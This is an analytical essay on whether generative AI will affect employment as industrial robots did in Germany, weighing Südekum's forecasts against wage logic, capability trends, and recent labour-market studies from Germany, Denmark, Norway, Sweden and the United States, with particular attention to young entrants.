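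The price of the machines also limits what employers will pay people. Suppose an AI system does an hour's worth of clerical work for five euros. An employer who considers its work equivalent to a person's will pay a person no more than that, which is well below the German minimum wage. If AI keeps getting cheaper, a single pay cut can win the work back only temporarily, and wages for the same tasks have to keep falling.

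Südekum conceded that some people may leave the labour force if pay falls below the least they are willing to work for. He insisted that this is different from involuntary unemployment, though he admitted that such distinctions may sound pedantic or even cynical. The distinction is real, but it makes his forecast much weaker than it sounds. Unemployment statistics count only people who are looking for work, so they leave out a 55-year-old translator whose rates collapse and who gives up looking. Millions fewer people could therefore be working without mass unemployment. To rule out large job losses, Südekum needs the stronger claim that employment itself will not fall much. The robot study did measure employment, but it covered robots rather than AI.

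### Where AI differs from robots

Robots are expensive, and a factory has to fit them into its production line. Even in 2018, very few German plants had any. Generative AI runs on computers that offices already own, often for a monthly subscription. According to IWH's *Künstliche Intelligenz und Arbeitsmarkt* (2026), 24 percent of German firms were using it in 2025, about three years after ChatGPT's release, and another 9 percent planned to. The Next Web cites a survey in which more than half of firms used it or expected to by the end of 2026.

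These percentages exaggerate the difference somewhat, because a firm where one person drafts emails with a chatbot counts as much as a car plant with a thousand robots. Two thirds of the firms in the IWH figures had no plans to use generative AI. Still, an employer can start using it without buying a machine, so high costs will probably delay adoption less than they did with robots or Südekum's cooking machines.

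AI also affects a much wider range of work. Robots displaced people in manufacturing, and the jobs that made up for the loss were mostly in business services such as IT, cleaning and security. Cleaners and guards remain hard to replace with software, but IT is now among the fields most exposed to AI. In a January 2026 release on the science news service idw, the Kiel Institute, an economic research centre, listed data analysts, software developers and translators among the most exposed occupations. It also warned that clerical work, assistant roles and call centres may partly disappear.

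In 2019, Südekum expected clerks, secretaries and lorry drivers to be at risk, and companies to look for IT specialists, data analysts and customer advisers. Several of the occupations he expected to grow are now exposed to AI. The Kiel Institute stresses that exposure does not mean the jobs will disappear, but these fields may not absorb displaced workers as they did when robots spread.

Education may offer less protection as well. Südekum expected highly qualified people to be among the winners of digitalisation and feared mainly for the middle of the wage scale. In the counties with many robots, more young people went to university. In *Wie ersetzbar ist Ihr Job durch KI?*, Zehr (2026) reports on new data for 400 occupations, which show that AI affects people who studied for a long time and earn well. Graduates may still be better off if AI makes them more productive, but the robot study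 does not support that expectation, because robots did not do graduates' work.

### How quickly the change could come

The speed of change matters for almost every part of Südekum's argument. Retirement can absorb a decline in clerical jobs only if the decline is slow, and wages and training take years to adjust.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported the length of tasks that models complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for them. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. By November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a set of new, harder tasks, and METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or roughly a tenfold increase per year. The tasks are largely software work, and the 27-hour figure applies to tasks with checkable answers.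 A 50% success rate is also too low for an employer who cannot easily tell which tasks failed.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) accept that capabilities will keep improving quickly, but expect human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Their view of the pace resembles Südekum's objection to Frey and Osborne that it can be technically possible to automate a job long before anyone does.

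The two positions are compatible, since METR measured what models can do and Kapoor and his coauthors are writing about what happens in workplaces. The disagreement that matters for jobs is whether better models also shorten the delay. They may, because an employer has to rearrange much less work around a system that can carry a project for several days than around one that needs checking every few minutes. But someone still has to answer for the result, and customers, courts and regulators change more slowly than software. Employment so far is consistent with slower change. *KI als Jobkiller für Berufseinsteiger?* (Ketheeswaran, 2026) reports no general decline in employment from AI in Germany, although it does report a small and growing negative effect on young people.

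If Kapoor and his coauthors are right, the adjustment to AI will look more like the adjustment to robots, and the German evidence becomes more useful. A slow transition would give people time to adjust, but it wouldn't guarantee them new work.

### If AI takes the new tasks too

Südekum also argues that technology creates occupations as well as removing them. Machines need maintenance and supervision, and in 2019 he gave the example of interface designers, an occupation he said was still unknown in 2013. New occupations typically grow faster than old ones, so they take in workers from shrinking ones.

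Most of this new work had to go to people in the case of robots, since a welding robot cannot program itself or sell the cars it welds. AI systems can already write software, test it and check other systems' output. Fersen (2026), in *Die Arbeit, die nicht wiederkommt*, argues that new tasks make up for displaced work only until machines can do the new tasks more cheaply than people too. This is a condition, not a forecast, but Südekum's argument has to assume that machines will not meet it, and the robot study could not test that assumption.

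Without that assumption, the argument from demand also fails. In the accounting example, higher output created jobs because every additional set of accounts still took some human work. The formula includes this condition, so it gives ever more jobs as productivity rises whenever the elasticity is above 1. If AI can do the entire job, the firm can meet any increase in demand with more computing power and no additional staff. The money that customers save also creates fewer jobs elsewhere if AI does the work there too.

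People could still find work. Customers may want a human teacher or carer, and the law may require a human judge. Computing power may also remain so scarce that companies reserve it for the most valuable tasks and leave others to people, even if AI could do all of them better. This is comparative advantage, which Südekum relies on when he says that people will concentrate on what they do relatively well. It explains why some work would remain, but it doesn't guarantee any minimum level of pay.

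Südekum's forecast of low unemployment could then be correct, but wages would be very low and many people would be outside the labour force. Most income would go to the owners of the machines. He took that danger seriously in 2018, when he called the ownership of robots the central question of digitalisation and recommended giving employees a share in company profits and capital. He rejected an unconditional basic income, partly because its supporters assumed that work was coming to an end. That objection would no longer hold if AI also took over the new tasks.

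## What data on AI in use show so far

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so economists can now use almost four years of employment data to check whether three findings from the German robot study also hold for AI: stable total employment, job security for existing factory workers, and fewer factory jobs for entrants. Südekum expected AI's effects not to differ fundamentally from those of robots.

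### Total employment

The most detailed figures for Germany come from the IAB analysis of October 2026 in which Ketheeswaran reported no general decline. It compares full-time employment since 2022 in occupations that AI affects strongly with those it affects less. According to IAB's press release *KI bisher kein Jobkiller, aber Berufseinsteiger zunehmend betroffen* (2026), employment of people aged 30 to 39 grew almost 6 percentage points more in the strongly affected occupations. Among those aged 40 to 64, the difference was about 5 points.

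These figures rule out a general collapse of the affected occupations up to 2025. But they don't show that AI created jobs, because AI affects graduate occupations more than others on average, and graduate occupations were already growing faster.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used US records from the payroll company ADP. Their main sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that ADP served continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into fifths using the middle version of Eloundou's exposure score, as rated by GPT-4. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment rose by about 6 percent overall and about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth. The sample excludes firms that closed, so it probably overstates growth, but this matters less for the comparison between occupations.

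Unlike the robot study, neither result measures a net effect on employment. Dauth and colleagues compared whole counties, so their estimate included service jobs that appeared near the automated factories. Comparing occupations shows only whether the exposed ones do worse than the rest. If an accountant loses a job to AI and becomes a train driver, the gap between the two groups widens although total employment is unchanged. If AI reduced employment equally in all occupations, the comparison would show no gap.

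### Workers who already had jobs

Gathmann, Grimm and Winkler (2024), in *AI, Task Changes in Jobs, and Worker Reallocation*, compared AI and robots directly, using German workers and the same method for both technologies. They searched about 7 million European patent documents from 1990 to 2018, found around 7,000 AI patents, and estimated which industries were likely to use each invention. Their measure is:

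AI exposure of an industry in year t = the sum, over all years from 1990 to t, of log(1 + the AI patents granted that year that the industry could use)

Because the measure uses a logarithm, a year with 100 patents adds only about twice as much as a year with ten. Gathmann and colleagues built a robot measure in the same way and matched both measures to social security records and surveys of what people do at work.

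Robots reduced routine tasks and increased non-routine ones. AI reduced some non-routine work, especially gathering information and investigating, and increased the monitoring of processes, which counts as routine. Most of this change happened within occupations.

Robots made workers more likely to stay at their original workplace, as Dauth and colleagues also found, but workers in industries with more AI moved to other employers more often. About half of these moves were within the same detailed industry, and the rest were to similar industries with less AI. Few people lost work altogether. Low-skilled workers had modest wage losses whether they moved or not, while high-skilled incumbents gained.

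Gathmann and colleagues found little displacement, which supports Südekum's view on the number of jobs. But their findings on which tasks are affected and how secure workers' jobs are at a given firm contradict his expectation that AI's effects would be similar to those of robots. The patents they studied, however, predate generative AI and cover inventions such as image recognition, and the most exposed industries made computers, consumer electronics and communication equipment. The study therefore provides little evidence about how language models affect office work.

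Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, provide better evidence on offices and measure actual AI use. In late 2024 they surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces. The workers were in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including office clerks, software developers, accountants and teachers. They linked the survey answers to official records of earnings and hours up to December 2024, then compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's release.

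In the Danish study, the average effects of chatbots on earnings and hours were close to zero, and the confidence intervals exclude effects larger than 2 percent. The same was true for people who used them daily. Dismissing people is cheap in Denmark, so strict employment protection is unlikely to explain why users' hours did not fall.

Chatbots changed what users did at work. About 85 percent of users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. Where employers actively promoted chatbots, roughly 17 percent of users had taken on new tasks, compared with about 8 percent elsewhere. Many of the new tasks involved checking AI output or fitting the tools into existing procedures, and teachers reported having to detect homework written by AI. These users resemble Südekum's gardener, who does other work while the robot mows. The findings cover the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, which needed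 a person to supervise almost everything they produced.

The American payroll records also show little sign that employers are replacing existing staff. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the share of workers leaving their jobs had fallen since 2022 in both more and less exposed occupations. Base pay for people who stayed at the same firm grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs, but the data exclude bonuses and overtime. They also cite suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed college graduates in California, so existing staff may be at risk in some places.

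### Entrants

The robot study's finding on entrants has the clearest parallel in the data on AI, although the size of the effect varies greatly between countries. In Germany, full-time employment of people aged 20 to 29 fell 1.2 percentage points more in occupations strongly affected by AI than in others. IAB reports that this relationship is not statistically significant but has grown stronger over time.

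In November 2026 the ifo Institute, an economic research centre in Munich, presented a new indicator that tracks employment and hiring by age in 140 occupations. Its *Frühindikator zeigt starke Wirkung von KI auf Berufschancen von Einsteigern* (2026) reports that employment of young entrants is falling in occupations highly exposed to AI, while overall employment is stable. In February the German government told the Greens in parliament that there was no empirical evidence that AI was systematically harming entrants, according to heise's *Federal Government*. The evidence has shifted slightly within a year.

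The American figures are far larger. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three fifths. Employment in the exposed group was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89/110 = 0.81), compared with 15 percent lower in July 2025. The shortfall arose because employers hired fewer young people.

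Growth in other occupations made up for most of the loss. The exposed occupations had held 57 percent of this age group's jobs, so their decline alone would have cut its total employment by about 6 percent, but the overall fall was 1.9 percent. In the robot study, too, young people mostly started their careers in another sector. The American entrants still fell behind older workers, because employment grew in every older age group, by as much as 11 percent.

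The 19 percent is not a reliable national figure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their payroll data with the American Community Survey, a large government survey, for 2022 to 2024. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth fell behind the least exposed fifth by 13.2 points in the payroll data, but by only 2.2 points in the survey, with an interval from a 5.5-point loss to a 1.1-point gain. The two sources agree closely in professional, information and financial services, at 23.1 and 21.3 points, and disagree most in education, health and public administration. The Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey, which may account for some of the difference.

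The contrast with Germany may come partly from the choice of age group. Among Americans aged 26 to 30, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 4.8 points by June 2026, with a standard error of 3.3. IAB's group of 20- to 29-year-olds includes many people in that age range.

Results from Scandinavia are mixed. Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) describes a Swedish study that found young people had more difficulty getting jobs in AI-related fields, while employment of older workers rose. For Norway, Facius and Iacono's *Labor Market Consequences of Generative AI* (2026) reports small negative estimates for young people that are not statistically significant.

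Humlum and Vestergaard found declining early-career employment in exposed Danish occupations. But the decline was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others, and their estimates are precise enough to rule out modest differences. This is the strongest evidence against blaming AI for the decline, at least up to the end of 2024. It isn't conclusive, because the comparison group used AI too. About 41 percent of workers whose employers had no chatbot policy, tools or training had still tried chatbots at work. Employers may also stop hiring juniors before adopting AI because they expect it to do that work later.

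Some of the clearest signs of AI's effect on employment concern people without degrees, although public debate has concentrated on graduates. IAB found that AI was associated with lower employment among young people in manufacturing and in non-graduate occupations. In American occupations with few graduates, the employment gap between jobs more and less exposed to AI extends to workers up to age 30. In occupations that mostly employ graduates, the fall in young people's employment depended less on exposure.

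Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment Among Recent College Graduates*, examined US unemployment from June to August 2026. Unemployment had not risen significantly among recent graduates compared with older graduates or young people without degrees, even when Wu included those who wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed. This is compatible with the payroll data, since a graduate who fails to become a programmer may take other work.

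### Other reasons for weak hiring

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Higher rates discourage investment and hiring, so they could have caused a decline that looks like an effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this and other explanations by adding controls for the characteristics of each occupation. The figures below compare 22- to 25-year-olds in the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI, at firms that ADP had served since January 2018.

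| Controls added | Employment gap by June 2026, percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Interest rates make almost no difference in this test. The measure of sensitivity to rates is based on changes before 2020 and mainly captures effects on goods-producing industries, so it may miss some of what happened in offices. But the gap also kept widening after rates peaked and began to fall, which is hard to explain by interest rates alone.

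Controlling for education makes a much bigger difference. Including the share of graduates halves the gap, which is then no longer significant at the 5 percent level. This smaller estimate is better if something other than AI has hurt graduates, such as lost learning during the pandemic. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge people acquire at university, the control removes part of AI's effect. The data cannot show which explanation is right, so the plausible range is wide.

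Earlier over-hiring explains some of the decline. Relative to the least exposed fifth, the most exposed occupations gained about 13 points during the pandemic boom, up to mid-2020, and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss reversed the boom, returning exposed occupations to roughly their 2018–2019 position by November 2022, and the later losses took them well below it. Excluding technology firms or computer occupations changes the result very little, so a correction in the technology sector cannot explain the whole decline.

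Facius and Iacono repeated their Norwegian analysis as if generative AI had arrived earlier than it did. For most age groups, the estimated effects were larger with this false date than with the real one, so at least part of the Norwegian decline continued an older trend.

The weak economy is the best-supported explanation in Germany. Employment of young people in occupations in struggling sectors fell by 4.2 percent between 2022 and 2025, and IAB researcher Oliver Schlenker considers AI's role rather minor by comparison. A downturn hits entrants first even without AI, because firms that neither hire nor fire keep their existing staff but take on no newcomers. The Swedish researchers likewise attribute the overall fall in job advertisements mainly to the economy.

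IWH reports that in 2025 vacancies fell more in knowledge, technical and creative occupations than in others, and that the number of highly qualified software developers looking for work had risen since 2023. It concludes that the figures cannot separate the effects of AI from those of the downturn or other structural changes.

Few German employers that are hiring no entrants give AI as the reason. In ifo Institut's *Jeder dritte Personalverantwortliche stellt aktuell keine Berufseinsteigenden mehr ein* (2026), a December survey with the job platform Stepstone, 29 percent of personnel managers said they were currently hiring no entrants. Only 4 percent of those gave AI and automation as the reason, or about 1 percent of all the managers surveyed. The question leaves out firms that still hire entrants but take fewer of them. Managers may also blame weak demand when part of the cause is that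 existing staff get more done with AI.

### What employers expect

Employers are more pessimistic about the future. In ifo's survey *A Quarter of Companies in Germany Expect Job Cuts* (June 2025), 27.1 percent of firms expected AI to lead to job cuts within five years, 5.2 percent expected additional jobs, and two thirds expected no change. Firms that expected cuts thought they would cut about 8 percent of their staff on average.

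If those firms employed 27.1 percent of all workers, their plans would remove about 2.2 percent of jobs over five years, or a little over 0.4 percent a year, not counting any jobs other firms add. This annual loss would be slightly more than the 0.3 percent by which Germany's labour force is projected to shrink in an average year. It would be noticeable, but far from mass unemployment.

The share of firms expecting job cuts was highest in industry, at 37.3 percent, while some IT service firms expected their workforce to grow by more than 10 percent. One would expect the reverse from exposure scores, which rate IT work as much more exposed to AI than factory work.

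Euro Security's *AI is transforming workforce planning* reports that almost half of the companies in ifo's 2026 survey thought AI could replace jobs in the future. A firm can consider job losses possible at some point without expecting any within five years, so this result does not show that the share expecting cuts has nearly doubled. Both surveys record opinions, and German companies had little experience with AI agents when ifo surveyed them in 2025.

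### A few years against twenty

The comparison with robots remains uneven because the studies differ in length and in how they measure the technology.

| Study | Country and period | Measure of the technology | Technology covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dauth and colleagues | Germany, 1994–2014 | Robots installed in each industry | Industrial robots |
| Gathmann and colleagues | Germany, patents from 1990–2018 | Patents an industry could use | AI before generative models |
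| Humlum and Vestergaard | Denmark, to December 2024 | Use reported by workers | Chatbots of 2023 and 2024 |
| IAB | Germany, 2022–2025 | How strongly AI affects an occupation | Generative AI up to 2025 |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | United States, to June 2026 | Mainly exposure scores | Generative AI up to mid-2026 |

Dauth and colleagues lacked data on individual employers, but they counted the robots that firms had installed, so they could express their result as jobs lost per robot. An AI exposure score has no such unit and is the same whether or not the employer uses AI. Friedrich and Kagerl found in *Künstliche Intelligenz in deutschen Betrieben* (2026) that, of the quarter of German establishments that use generative AI, only around half have spent money on it. Most workers in exposed occupations may therefore work where AI has changed very little so far, which would make its effect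 look smaller than it is at firms that use it heavily.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly avoid this weakness by using data on how people use Anthropic's model Claude. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where users mainly hand whole tasks to Claude, and did not fall in the same way where users mainly use it to support their own work. Interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce that pattern, so it is some of the better evidence that AI is involved. Still, the data cover users of only one product and do not show which employers adopted it.

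The larger problem is that the data cover only a few years. Most of the harm from robots came in the second decade, so a study that stopped after three or four years would probably have found none. Stable total employment since 2022 is therefore weak evidence about the next ten years.

AI has also changed much faster over these years than robots did. Most of the growth METR measured in the length of tasks models can complete came after the Danish records ended, and some came after the American payroll data ended. Employers also need time to reorganise work around a new model, so even the latest employment figures mostly reflect what earlier systems could do.
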